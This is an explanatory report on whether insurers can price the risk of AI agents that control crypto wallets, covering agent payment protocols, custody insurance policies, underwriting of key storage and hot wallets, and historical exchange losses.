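# Can insurers price the risk of autonomous agents that hold assets?

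## What it means to price a risk, and how software comes to hold assets

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with little or no human approval of each step. Since 2025, a growing number of those actions have been payments. A developer puts money into a digital wallet and gives an agent the means to spend it on data, computing power or the services of other software. Agents have already lost money through their own mistakes and because outsiders tricked them. Insurers have covered a similar risk since the 2010s, when they began insuring companies that keep digital assets and can lose them in a single transfer. Whether they can do the same for agents depends on whether they can price the risk.

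The question matters in 2026 partly because insurers already carry much of the risk without charging for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is silent cover, which exists only because older policies don't exclude AI losses. Insurers have started to add those exclusions, so companies are looking for affirmative cover, in which the policy expressly names AI losses. The same paper cites a survey in which over 90% of business leaders wanted cover tailored to generative AI and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for it. However, the respondents did not have to commit to buying it, and the paper's lead author works for a firm that would profit from the demand. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the notes of a June meeting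 that the law firm sponsored, also records a suggestion that insurance should be required for higher-value agent transactions.

### A priced risk

An insurer has priced a risk when it can state a premium that it expects to cover its losses, costs and capital, and that customers will pay. The second condition is as important as the first, because an insurer can always set a premium so high that it cannot lose. Trout and colleagues write that cover remains theoretical until insurers can reliably profit at premiums that customers are willing to pay.

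Suppose a company's agent controls a wallet containing $50,000, and the chance of losing all of it in a given year is 1%. The expected loss is 0.01 × $50,000, or $500 a year. An insurer that charged $500 would break even on claims over the long run, but would have nothing left for staff, for the capital it must keep ready, or for the possibility that the true chance is 2%. So it adds an extra charge, called a loading. A loading of $300 brings the premium to $800. The company will pay $800 to avoid an expected loss of $500 only if losing $50,000 at once would do it serious harm, which is why small firms insure things that large firms do not.

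Most of the difficulty is in estimating the 1% chance. If the insurer knows only that the chance is between 0.2% and 5%, the expected loss is between $100 and $2,500. A premium high enough to cover the top of that range is at least twenty-five times the expected loss of the safest customers.

Textbooks differ on how many conditions a risk must meet before an insurer can price it. Five cover the ground.

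1. There are enough similar exposures. On one $50,000 wallet the insurer is gambling: the standard deviation of the yearly loss, about $5,000, is ten times the expected loss. Across 1,000 such wallets that fail independently, the insurer expects ten losses a year, give or take three, and the standard deviation of the total falls to roughly 31% of its mean.

2. The insurer can verify losses. It has to establish that a loss occurred, how large it was, and that a cause within the policy produced it.

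3. The maximum loss is bounded. A policy does this partly by contract, through the limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. The limit has to be one the insurer can afford. For the same expected loss, a wider spread of outcomes forces it to hold more capital, and Trout and colleagues point out that once a single loss can dwarf all the other policies together, selling more policies adds exposure faster than it adds premium.

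4. Accumulation is limited, so that one cause does not produce claims on many policies at once. Suppose the 1,000 wallets all depend on one piece of software, and one flaw would empty them all. The expected loss is still $500,000 a year, but it now takes the form of a 1% chance of losing $50 million, against a premium income of $800,000.

5. Adverse selection and moral hazard are manageable. Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier customers to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart. If half the customers have a 0.2% chance of loss and half have 1.8%, the average is 1% and $800 looks adequate. The careful half, who expect to lose $100 a year, decline to pay it. The insurer keeps the other half, who cost $900 each. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss: a company with full cover has less reason to restrict what its agent can spend.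 Insurers answer with inspections before they sell, and with a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the policyholder bears.

All five conditions are matters of degree, and insurers write business that falls short on one of them by charging a larger loading or setting a smaller limit. Commercial nuclear power never offered many exposures or much loss data, yet according to Trout and colleagues, its insurers' prices were remarkably accurate by the 1970s. Agents make the fifth condition harder to meet because the safeguards that separate a good risk from a bad one are hard to see from outside. Two agents that give financial advice by telephone may look alike on an application form even if only one has output filters and a person supervising it.

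### Keys, and transfers that nobody can take back

Most of the money that agents spend directly takes the form of digital assets on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The ledger records the amount held at each address, and anyone who knows an address's private key, a secret number, can transfer assets from it. A wallet is the software or device that stores the key. It makes a payment by signing a message that contains the amount and the recipient. The network checks the signature against the address and adds the transfer to the ledger. The network does not check whether the owner intended the transfer. If someone makes a transfer with valid credentials and permission to use them, it is authorised even if it was a mistake.

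*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes the private key as a bearer asset, like a banknote. Anyone who has the key has control, whereas an ordinary software credential gives access to particular functions and its issuer can revoke it. The survey also explains that to reverse a finalised transfer, the network would have to break the rules by which its computers agree on the ledger. An agent that pays as it works needs its key, or a delegated version of it, on a system connected to the internet, but a custodian can keep most of its keys offline.

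Payers sometimes get their money back, either because the recipient returns it or because the parties used an escrow contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the payment until the sale completes. One such contract, for merchants on Base, a blockchain developed by the crypto exchange Coinbase, completed 168,413 payments and refunded 70 in August 2026, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). Escrow does not help recover stolen money, because someone has to choose it before the payment and a thief will not do so.

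Card payments, by contrast, can be reversed. A cardholder can dispute a charge, and the network's rules may return the money from the merchant in what is known as a chargeback. In the United States, federal rules also protect consumers against electronic transfers from their bank accounts started by someone without actual authority. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, note that those protections do not extend to payments made natively in crypto. Even for bank accounts, it is unsettled whether a consumer who gives an agent the account credentials has authorised whatever the agent does. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research the company commissioned, concedes that card dispute windows and evidence rules assume one clear order placed at human speed, and that there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong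 in a chain of agents paying other agents.

The difference affects the size of an insurance claim. On a card network, a merchant or bank may cover part of the loss from a bad payment before an insurer pays anything. On a blockchain, the owner usually loses the full amount within seconds.

### Owning, controlling and requesting

Saying that an agent "has" money can mean quite different things, but the legal owner is a person or a company. Clifford Chance says there is no recognised legal framework even for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent has legal personality. The owner therefore suffers any loss and would buy the insurance policy.

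Control of an asset is the power to transfer it. An agent that holds the private key to an address has unilateral control of everything there. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that this standard arrangement suits autonomous agents badly and recommends delegated authority instead. Programmable accounts make this possible by letting the owner issue the agent a temporary key that works only up to a certain sum, for a certain period or with approved recipients, and that the owner can revoke.

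An agent with neither kind of key can still draft a transaction for a person to approve. Algithami separates systems that only propose transactions from those with delegated execution and those that sign on their own. *SoK* (2026), a study of the security of agents in commerce, similarly counts a system as an autonomous financial agent only if it operates without human approval of each transaction, and it classes tools that wait for confirmation as co-pilots. Its definition covers delegated card and account credentials as well as crypto wallets.

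For an insurer, an agent holds assets if it controls them, meaning that it can complete a transfer without a person's approval, whether it signs with a full key or a restricted one. A spending cap, which software outside the AI model enforces, reduces how much the agent holds, but the agent can still make payments within the cap without approval.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among the field's misconceptions, because the wallet removes the human approval step but the operator can still shut down the servers on which the agent runs. The insurer can therefore question and inspect the operator and hold it to conditions. Shutting down the servers does not, however, reverse a payment that has already settled.

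### The payment protocols

Four standards for agent payments dominate discussion.

- x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025, inserts a payment into an ordinary web request.
- AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, came from Google and gives merchants and payment companies a way to verify, through signed mandates, that a user authorised an agent's purchase.
- ACP, the Agentic Commerce Protocol of OpenAI and Stripe, lets a user complete a purchase from a merchant inside a conversation with an AI assistant.
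- MPP, the Machine Payments Protocol of Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, handles payments between machines for services such as data and AI computation.

Only x402 leaves a complete public record, so most of the evidence concerns it. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes how a payment works. The agent asks a server for something, and the server replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation attached, and an intermediary called a facilitator verifies the authorisation, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee. By value, 99.6% of payments are in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar. The dollar value of the wallet therefore barely changes, so an insurer avoids the price swings that custody insurers face with bitcoin.

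A valid signature shows an insurer that the credential worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent bought what its owner wanted. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "authority gap" in which the commerce protocol can specify the merchant, the order and the amount, but the token's program enforces only the fields that the wallet signed. The gap appeared as predicted in all 31,800 of the paper's trials on copies of deployed code. Of the 26,653 real USDC authorisations it sampled on Base, 98.7% took a form that anyone with the signature could have submitted.

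### How much money agents move

According to Chainalysis research reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026), x402 payments on Base had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. The typical new wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit.

The payment count greatly overstates how much of this is commerce. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days to June 2026. In 85% of the payments, the money never reached anyone outside the payer's own cluster of linked wallets. The value of independent demand lies between $188,000, which they could trace to a service they could name, and $20.3 million, which they could not show to be manufactured. Inflating the count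 is cheap because facilitators pay the fees, and reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000.

Hodge, who works at the analytics firm TRM Labs, tried to separate payments made by agents from those made by simple scripts. The firm found $52.7 million of x402 payments across three blockchains since May 2025, of which $25.6 million looked like commerce. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that $25.6 million, or $154,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. The monthly figure for 2026 is $5,000 to $11,000, which may be too low because the test counts an agent that repeatedly pays one service the same price as a script.

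Much larger totals have been published, but they include transfers other than agent payments. Bitquery counted $2.59 billion in August 2026 for the type of signed transfer that x402 uses, but 88% of it passed through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains. After removing two repetitive loops of tiny payments, its analysts estimated real agent commerce at about 2.2 million payments a month.

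Shopping agents on card networks are a separate case. Hobart-Williams (2026) reports in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that Mastercard has cited research in which agents mediate 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. "Mediate" is a broad term, so the figures may well include purchases that a person confirmed at the end. Visa's chief executive said in October that the business "remains very small", with automatic payment of company invoices likely to be among the first uses to catch on.

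So far, the operators of agents with money are mainly developers who give their agents budgets for computing and data, and platforms that keep wallets for their customers' agents and fill those wallets from a shared treasury. Activity is extremely concentrated. Bitquery found one wallet on Base that had paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days, or about three times a second.

On the first condition of insurability, the market starts small. At $11,000 a month, all the agents that TRM Labs could identify with some confidence would move $132,000 in a year, less than three of the $50,000 wallets in the example above hold. An insurer's exposure, though, is whatever the agent has the power to send, because an agent that spends seven-tenths of a cent at a time can still lose its entire balance in one transfer. The second condition is also a problem because nothing on a blockchain shows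 who controls an address, as Ling and colleagues stress. A company that moved its agent's balance to another of its own wallets and reported a theft could leave the same public record as a genuine victim.

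## What custody insurance covers

A custodian is a company that holds digital assets for clients such as funds, banks and exchanges. The assets exist only as entries on the ledger, so the custodian stores private keys. Insurers began covering custodians by adapting policies they had written for vaults, but a key is information, which changes the risk. James Croome, an underwriter at Arch Insurance, told the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright in 2022 that insurers protect physical possession of tangible valuables, but with crypto they protect knowledge of the key. Insurers therefore need to rewrite the policy completely.

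A thief can copy a key without removing it, so the custodian may learn of the theft only when the assets move, perhaps months later, whereas stolen gold is missing from the vault. The weight of gold also limits how much a thief can take, while a 64-character key controls everything at its address, whether that is $500 or $500 million. If a fire destroys every copy of a key, the assets stay on the public ledger but nobody can ever move them, a kind of loss that doesn't happen with gold. Backups guard against this loss but give thieves more copies to steal.

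### Hot, cold and in between

A hot wallet keeps its keys on systems connected to the internet. In cold storage, the custodian generates the keys offline and keeps them there. To move assets out of cold storage, someone has to take the transaction to the offline device, sign it and bring the signature back. This is slow, but a remote hacker can't connect to the device.

Large holders use both hot and cold storage. The iShares Bitcoin Trust ETF is a BlackRock fund that held $67.4 billion at the end of 2025. Its annual report, *Form 10-K*, says that its main custodian, a Coinbase company, keeps the keys to the fund's vault balance in cold storage. But when the fund buys or sells, its bitcoin passes through a trading balance at another Coinbase company, which pools customers' assets across hot and cold wallets and does not disclose the share held in each. A daily sweep returns the bitcoin to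 the vault.

"Warm" storage has no agreed definition. Usually the signing system has a network connection, but a person or a separate device must approve each transfer. Custodians also split control of an address. A multi-signature wallet might require two of three keys. Multi-party computation (MPC) divides one key into shares on separate devices, which jointly produce a signature without ever assembling the key. The shares can be kept on connected servers or in separate vaults, so splitting a key does not by itself take it offline. Cover for an MPC system under the insurance broker Lockton's *LEAP Digital Asset Custody (DAC) Insurance Facility* therefore depends on how the custodian has set it up.

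### Specie and crime policies

Specie insurers traditionally covered fine art, bullion and jewellery, both in storage and in transit. As custodians moved keys offline, Lockton's *Cryptocurrency insurance* explains, these insurers extended their policies to crypto. A specie policy of the kind Lockton arranges pays in three situations:

- a fire, flood, windstorm, earthquake or other natural peril destroys the devices that store keys or parts of keys;
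- an employee or outsider steals those devices from the storage site;
- an employee or outsider steals or copies keys in transit from the site.

Under Lockton's description of theft, the thief must be present at the storage location. Using malware to steal the same key remotely would not count, although the client would lose just as much. Other custodians have bought policies with broader wording, so the word "specie" alone does not show what a policy covers.

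A crime policy covers theft and fraud by employees or outsiders, including theft over a network, and is the usual form for hot wallets. The iShares Bitcoin Trust ETF report describes two such policies. Coinbase's is intended to cover employee fraud and collusion, physical loss, damage to key material, hacking and fraudulent transfer. The policy at Anchorage, the fund's reserve custodian, adds forgery and "social engineering", meaning that an outsider deceives an employee into sending the money. Both policies therefore overlap with specie cover. Komainu, a custodian that has bought insurance for seven years, says in its guide *Understanding Insurance in Digital Asset Custody* (2026) that crime cover is broader and more expensive than specie cover, and that custodians usually combine the two.

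A single break-in can involve several other policies. Suppose a hacker breaks into a custodian's network and steals customer records and $20 million from a hot wallet. The custodian's cyber policy would typically pay for investigators, restoring the systems and notifying customers. The crime policy would cover the stolen $20 million. If clients then sued the custodian for careless work, its professional liability policy, also known as errors and omissions cover, would pay for the defence and any damages. Price Forbes' *Crypto & Digital Assets Insurance*, a broker's guide, makes the same distinction between cyber cover, which protects systems and data, and digital asset cover, which protects the assets and their keys.

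A custodian that buys these policies from different insurers may find each insurer arguing that another should pay. Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, began selling cyber, technology liability and crime cover together in July 2025, partly to close such gaps, Insurance Journal reported.

In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) pays depositors if their bank fails, but it does not cover lost or stolen keys. Coinbase says it set up its pooled bank accounts so that FDIC insurance can cover each American customer's dollars, to the extent that Coinbase holds them as cash at insured banks. The insurance does not cover crypto. BitGo (2022), announcing a larger insurance policy, warns that neither the FDIC nor the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which helps customers of failed brokers, protects digital assets in custody.

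### The wording that decides a claim

Crime policies for ordinary businesses generally cover "money", "securities" and sometimes "other property". They usually define money as currency, coins and banknotes, and securities as instruments that represent money or property. Bitcoin fits neither definition well. A stablecoin comes closer to representing money, since its issuer promises to redeem it for a dollar, but a policyholder might have to go to court to settle whether it is covered. Custody policies avoid this dispute by expressly naming digital assets.

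Older policies can also fail to cover crypto theft because they require a "physical" loss. Actuarial Review's *So, Your Crypto Got Hacked…Which Insurance Pays for It?* describes a Virginia man who claimed on his homeowner's policy after someone emptied his crypto wallet. The court found that he had not suffered a "direct physical loss", and he received nothing. A custodian's policy is very different from a homeowner's, but a claim under any policy whose wording predates the asset could be denied for a similar reason.

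According to Price Forbes, crime and specie policies for crypto can cover the theft or destruction of the media that store private keys, but not unexplained loss. The custodian has to show how the assets disappeared, and a gap between its records and the ledger is not enough. Art and bullion insurers use the same exclusion to avoid paying for bad stocktaking. The exclusion matters more for crypto because a thief who copied a key may leave no evidence of how they did it, and the public ledger does not show whether a theft was staged. It protects the insurer against fraud, but it also leaves some honest custodians with poor logs unpaid for real losses.

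Price Forbes also lists protocol failure as an exclusion. If a flaw in a blockchain's own rules let someone create or seize coins, every custodian on that blockchain could suffer losses at once, however well it guarded its keys. Insurers have similar concerns about smart contracts, the programs that hold and move assets on a blockchain. According to Actuarial Review, traditional policies don't cover losses from flaws in these programs. Separate cover has developed for such losses, some of it from online mutuals whose members vote on claims. But Komainu reports that some crime policies now expressly cover the manipulation or fraudulent use of a smart contract, and Price Forbes offers professional liability cover for code exploits.

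Custody policies do not pay for a fall in the price of an asset, but the price still affects the size of a claim. Price Forbes says that policies often value assets at the market price at the time of loss. A custodian that holds 1,000 bitcoin at $60,000 each might buy a limit of $60 million. If the price then rises to $90,000 and a thief takes everything, the loss is $90 million but the policy pays at most $60 million. Because the custodian owes its clients bitcoin, the shortfall grows if the price rises again before the insurer pays. If the thief copied a key, the parties may also disagree about whether the loss happened when the key was copied or when the assets moved.

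Policies normally exclude insolvency too, because a client who cannot withdraw assets from a bankrupt custodian has suffered a credit loss, and the keys may still be safe. The distinction is harder to apply when an insider's theft causes the bankruptcy. The result then depends on whether the policy covers dishonesty by senior executives as well as ordinary staff.

For agents, the most important exclusion concerns authorised transfers. Crime insurers cover theft, but they commonly refuse to pay when someone with valid authority sent the assets voluntarily. An employee who pays a convincing fake invoice has sent the money voluntarily, so insurers sell social engineering cover as an add-on. When an employee types the wrong address, no crime is involved, and neither list in the iShares report includes such mistakes.

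A similar dispute can arise between a custodian and its customer. Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Crime Wave Spurs ‘Insurance’ Boom Teeming With Fine Print* (2026) reports that Matthew Allan lost nearly $100,000 in bitcoin from his Coinbase account. He paid $29.99 a month for a subscription that promised up to $1 million of account protection. Coinbase replied that customers are responsible for activity on their accounts even when their credentials are compromised, and that Allan had not turned on the security settings the protection required. Coinbase itself made this promise to subscribers, separately from its crime policy. Still, customers who see a large insurance figure may not realise that it covers break-ins at the custodian and not compromises of their own credentials.

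### How much cover the market offers

Capacity is the most cover that insurers will together provide for one customer. In August 2022, James Knox of the broker Aon told S&P Global reporters that capacity was about $900 million for cold storage and $75 million for hot or warm storage (Dyson, Dumaual and Jacobs, 2022). Some newer insurers of hot and warm wallets would risk no more than $5 million each. Two months later, Insurance Journal's *Lockton Launches Digital Asset Custody Insurance Facility* reported Lockton's estimate of more than $850 million for custody cover in London.

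Price Forbes now puts specie capacity at more than $1.2 billion and says that crime limits can exceed $100 million. It has arranged a $1 billion specie programme and a $100 million crime programme. If the current figures are comparable with those from 2022, both markets have grown by about a third, and cold storage still attracts twelve times as much cover as hot wallets. However, the two sets of figures come from different brokers, and brokers have a reason to advertise large numbers. Price Forbes also says on the same page that most applications for digital asset cover do not lead to a quote.

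Other evidence points to moderate growth. Komainu wrote in April 2026 that cover was widening each year and pricing was improving. It attributed this to clearer regulation, insurers' greater experience and a soft market, in which insurers compete hard for business. Only a few insurers will lead a specie programme, setting the terms that others join, while more compete to write crime cover. Individual insurers still commit small amounts to hot wallets. Mosaic's maximum for crime cover, for example, is 5 million in pounds, dollars or euros, according to Insurance Journal. A custodian that wants $100 million of cover has to combine commitments from many insurers.

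A famous customer can get more cover than market-wide estimates suggest. CoinDesk's *$255 Million* reported that Coinbase disclosed a limit of $255 million in April 2019, more than three times Knox's later figure for hot wallets. Coinbase's Philip Martin argued that firms should concentrate on insuring hot wallets, because assets in cold storage are at less risk. Coinbase had a commercial interest in saying so, since its rival BitGo had just announced $100 million of cold storage cover. His argument is still sound within limits, because insurers offer the most cover where theft is hardest.

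Agents that make payments use online keys, so their operators would have to buy insurance in the smaller market. Its size is not yet a constraint, because a $100 million limit would cover the full contents of 2,000 wallets holding $50,000 each.

### What $250 million covers at BitGo

BitGo's prospectus for its January 2026 public offering describes insurance of up to $250 million from a group of insurers in Lloyd's of London and the European market. The policy covers assets in cold storage at BitGo's trust companies against theft or copying of private keys, theft or dishonesty by employees or executives, and loss of keys. In its 2022 announcement, BitGo specified that the trust company must hold all of the keys, so a client who keeps one of the keys to a shared wallet falls outside those terms.

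BitGo's platform protected over $100 billion of assets at the end of September 2025, so the $250 million insurance limit was no more than 0.25% of the total. That percentage understates the insured share, because the total includes wallets that clients control themselves. But even if only a tenth of the assets had qualified for cover, the limit would have been 2.5% of the qualifying assets' value.

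Clients share BitGo's $250 million limit. When the limit was $100 million, it applied to all clients together, according to Blockworks' *BitGo Broadens Insurance to Cover Over $100M*. If thieves took $1 billion from the insured wallets and BitGo divided a full payout in proportion to the losses, a client who lost $10 million would receive $2.5 million from the insurance. BitGo would have to pay the rest itself, if it was liable and had the money. Clients can sometimes buy a separate limit that they don't share. Komainu has arranged for its clients to buy up to $820 million of such cover.

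Coinbase's policy works the same way. The iShares Bitcoin Trust ETF report warns that all of Coinbase's customers share the insurance and that it may be insufficient, but does not give the limit. Coinbase held the full keys to $376.1 billion of customers' assets at the end of 2025, so even a $1 billion limit would have covered less than 0.3% of them.

Custodians reply that nobody needs to insure everything. Komainu says that full cover would usually be prohibitively expensive and is not normal in traditional finance either. Whether partial cover is enough depends largely on how much one incident can take. The iShares report says that its Coinbase custodian opens new cold wallets to keep the value of each in line with its insurance limit, and that the custodian's liability is capped at $100 million per cold storage address. At $100 million per address, the fund's $67.4 billion would occupy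 at least 674 addresses. If a thief obtained one key, insurers could then pay for the loss in full. The arrangement protects much less against a flaw or a dishonest insider that compromises many keys at once.

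## How underwriters judge and price keys, hot wallets and controls

An underwriter decides whether an insurer should accept a risk and what to charge for it. Suppose a custodian holds $500 million for its clients, 98% in cold storage and 2% in hot wallets, and wants insurance for the first time. If the firm has never lost anything, the underwriter learns little from its record, because a careless custodian could have the same record through luck. The underwriter has to judge the firm by how it creates its keys, where it keeps them and who can use them.

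### Creating and copying keys

If the software that generates a private key uses too little randomness, a thief can guess the key without access to the custodian's systems. If one employee generates the key alone, that employee can keep a copy and use it years later.

Custodians guard against both by creating their most important keys in a ceremony. Several employees, and often an outside auditor, meet in a room with no network connection. They start a computer that has never been online, check that its software is the version they expect, generate the keys and store them on hardware devices or paper. They then seal the devices in numbered bags and erase or destroy the computer. Everyone present signs a log, and a camera films the procedure but not the keys. The log also helps with a later claim under a policy that excludes unexplained loss, because a list of everyone who has been near a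 key narrows the possible explanations for the loss.

Backups need as much care as the original keys. *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure* (Moore, Christin and Szurdi, 2016) describes two early exchanges that lost large sums. Bitomat.pl reportedly lost all its users' funds, about 17,000 bitcoin, when an improper server restart destroyed data. Thieves took about 24,000 bitcoin from Bitfloor after reaching backup copies of its keys. An underwriter therefore looks for encrypted copies in at least two places and a rule that no employee can both reach a copy and decrypt it. The custodian should also have tried restoring a wallet from its backups to check that they work.

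### Approving a transfer

Multi-signature wallets follow an M-of-N rule, under which any M of the N keys can approve a transfer. For a given N, raising M makes theft less likely but makes the custodian more likely to lose access. Suppose each key independently has a 2% chance each year of being stolen and a 2% chance of being lost. With a single key, the yearly chance of theft is 2%, and so is the chance of losing access. Under a two-of-three scheme, thieves need two keys and the custodian can manage without one, so both chances fall to 0.12%. Requiring all three keys cuts the chance of theft to less than one in 100,000, but losing any key would then freeze the assets, and the chance of that is 5.9%.

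Those figures assume that the keys fail independently. If there is also a 0.5% yearly chance that a single event, such as a flaw in the signing software, exposes all three keys, the yearly chance of theft under two-of-three rises to 0.62%. That event accounts for about four-fifths of the total, so more signers would barely reduce that chance. The underwriter learns more by asking whether the devices come from different makers, whether the signers work in different places and whether one administrator can reset everybody's access.

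Multi-party computation, which splits one key into shares, has the same arithmetic and the same weakness. Some systems also replace the shares periodically without changing the wallet's address, so a thief can't combine a share copied before a replacement with one copied after it. But the devices holding the shares usually run the same supplier's software, so the underwriter has to assess the supplier as well as the custodian.

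In its advice on cold storage, Lockton also recommends rules on who can transact and how much they can send. A signing limit caps the amount a dishonest or mistaken employee can send. With an approved-recipient list, or whitelist, the custodian names permitted addresses in advance, so a thief with stolen credentials cannot simply enter a new one. This protection depends on the procedure for changing the list. If the employee who requests a transfer can also add the recipient, the list does little more than prevent typing errors.

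A delay gives someone time to cancel a bad transfer before it becomes irreversible. It works best when the person checking the transfer uses a different system from the one that prepared it, because a compromised computer can show the same false details throughout the waiting period. Delays also cost money. A custodian can make clients wait a day for assets in cold storage, but it keeps a hot wallet because clients want some of their assets immediately.

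Safes, vaults and cameras protect devices from theft. Lockton also mentions GPS-linked hardware, which can tie a key's use to a location. None of these measures reduces the risk that an authorised person at the right location approves the wrong transaction.

### Conditions during the policy

Insurers sometimes require the custodian to move its assets to an account with a newly created key when the policy begins. Anyone who copied the old key can then access only an empty account. This protects the insurer from paying for a theft that was already under way and makes the date of a loss harder to dispute. The move is risky because all the assets go through a single procedure, so a careful firm sends a small test amount first.

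Lockton also advises custodians to tell their insurers immediately when circumstances change, including when co-signers change roles. For example, if one signer in a two-of-three scheme leaves and another signer temporarily looks after their device, the scheme still requires two approvals, but one employee can give both.

An independent surveyor can check whether people follow the written procedures, but insurers do not always require a survey. When Lockton launched its custody facility in October 2022, it advertised access to the full London market "without the need for third-party surveys", according to Insurance Journal. Skipping the survey saves the custodian time and money, but it makes the underwriter more dependent on the custodian's own account, which most benefits custodians with poor controls.

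### What Lloyd's told its underwriters

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace in which separately managed groups of investors, called syndicates, provide insurance. In 2018 it issued guidance on crypto in Market Bulletin Y5196, and the text appears in its handbook *Performance Management* (2024). Lloyd's did not prescribe a particular wallet or number of signers. It expected syndicates to evaluate:

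- the security and confidentiality of private keys, and whether the policy covers hot storage, cold storage or both;
- the integrity of the code behind the insured risk, and how later updates change that risk;
- hacking, technical failure, splits in a blockchain and the possibility that people stop maintaining it;
- who the policyholder is, when some of the parties are anonymous or decentralised;
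- whether the law permits the cover;
- the volatility of the asset's price.

Annual insurance handles software updates poorly. An underwriter may inspect version 4 of a custodian's signing software in January and be insuring version 9 by June, whereas a vault door doesn't change in that way. The insurer can require notice of important updates, but someone has to decide which ones are important, and a small change to a screen can matter as much as a change to the cryptography.

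Lloyd's also advised syndicates to keep supporting documents where appropriate, such as audit reports, regulatory permissions and contracts with outside suppliers. Syndicates needed prior approval to sell crypto cover to consumers or to let another firm write it on their behalf. These requirements dealt with the insurer's competence as much as the custodian's security.

Its rule on limits was stricter. A policy had to have a limit in ordinary currency that stayed fixed for the whole term. With a fixed limit, a syndicate knows the most it can lose even if bitcoin triples in price. The wording also had to explain how to value a crypto asset after a loss.

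Yet in February 2020 Lloyd's (2020) announced a policy whose limit rose and fell with crypto prices. The syndicate Atrium created it with Coincover, a company that protects crypto wallets, and other Lloyd's insurers shared the risk. It covered theft from hot wallets, with limits starting at £1,000. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Five things all underwriters should know about cryptocurrency*, most insurers active in crypto had until then been interested only in cold storage. Lloyd's did not explain in its announcement how the policy fitted the 2018 rule.

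A moving limit shifts the risk of rising prices from the customer to the insurer. If a hot wallet holds $10 million of ether and the price rises by half, the insurer now covers $15 million. Its expected loss also rises by half, so it is undercharging unless the premium adjusts too. Because crypto prices tend to rise together, the insurer's exposure grows on all such policies at once. It needs either spare capital or a ceiling on its total exposure, and a ceiling brings back some of the shortfall in cover that the moving limit was meant to remove.

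The 2018 rule may no longer apply. The June 2024 edition of the handbook shows Lloyd's edits, and the crypto section appears to have a page number only in the old version of the contents list. This suggests that Lloyd's withdrew the special guidance, although syndicates still need Lloyd's to agree to their business plans.

### Pricing the hot wallet

The custodian in the example has 2% of its $500 million in hot wallets, so a remote thief could steal $10 million. If the chance of a total theft is 2% a year, the expected annual loss is $200,000. With a loading of 60%, as in the earlier example of a $50,000 wallet, the premium is $320,000. Insurers often express the price as a rate on line, which is the premium divided by the limit. For a $10 million limit, the rate on line is 3.2%.

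Both inputs can change the price enormously. The table gives the expected yearly loss before any loading.

| Share held hot | Amount exposed | 0.5% chance of total theft | 2% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | $5 million | $25,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| 2% | $10 million | $50,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| 5% | $25 million | $125,000 | $500,000 | $1.25 million |
| 10% | $50 million | $250,000 | $1 million | $2.5 million |

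The largest figure is a hundred times the smallest, for a custodian of the same size. Of the two inputs, the underwriter can verify the share of assets in hot wallets, but nobody can look up the probability. Anyone with the wallet addresses can check that share against the public ledger, and the insurer can make a maximum share a condition of the policy.

The share of assets held in hot wallets can understate the possible loss, because a wallet's balance at midnight may be far below its balance at noon. Many custodians also refill a hot wallet when it runs low. If the refill is automatic, a thief who empties a $10 million wallet may find another $10 million in it an hour later. The underwriter needs to know the most that can pass through the wallet before a person notices something wrong, which may be several times the average balance.

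The cold storage holds $490 million, so even a 0.05% yearly chance of losing everything, or once in 2,000 years on average, gives an expected loss of $245,000 a year, more than the hot wallet's $200,000. An insurer that offers a $100 million limit takes on $50,000 of that expected loss and leaves the rest with the custodian. At those probabilities, a dollar of cold storage cover costs one-fortieth as much as a dollar of hot wallet cover, before loadings. But the comparison depends on the 0.05% figure, and no insurer has watched enough custodians for long enough to confirm a probability that small.

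Actual rates on line would show what probabilities insurers assume, but brokers tend to publish limits and disclose prices only to their clients. Lockton's *Digital asset opportunities fuel insurer competition*, a market report from early 2025, reports only the direction of prices, which were falling for most buyers across every form of cover.

### What the record of losses shows

Researchers have better data on crypto exchanges than on custodians, because exchanges publish their trades and their customers complain in public when money disappears. Exchanges usually keep their customers' keys, so it is reasonable to compare them with custodians, although trading brings risks that a pure custodian avoids.

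Moore and Christin studied 40 bitcoin exchanges up to January 2013 in *Beware the Middleman*. Eighteen had closed and nine had suffered a security breach. They used a proportional hazards model, which estimates how each characteristic of an exchange multiplies its risk of closing at any given time. The model can include exchanges that were still open, even though their final lifetimes were unknown. Each doubling of an exchange's daily trading volume was associated with a 16% lower risk of closure.

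Breaches, by contrast, were more likely at exchanges with higher trading volume. In Moore and Christin's logistic regression, which relates an exchange's characteristics to its odds of a breach, each doubling of volume multiplied those odds by about 1.67. For an exchange that had operated for a year, the estimated chance of a breach was 20% at 275 bitcoin traded a day and 70% at 5,570. An insurer that preferred large, established exchanges would have avoided some business failures, which custody policies normally exclude, and taken on more of the thefts that those policies cover. However, the estimated effect of volume was very imprecise because the data included only nine breaches.

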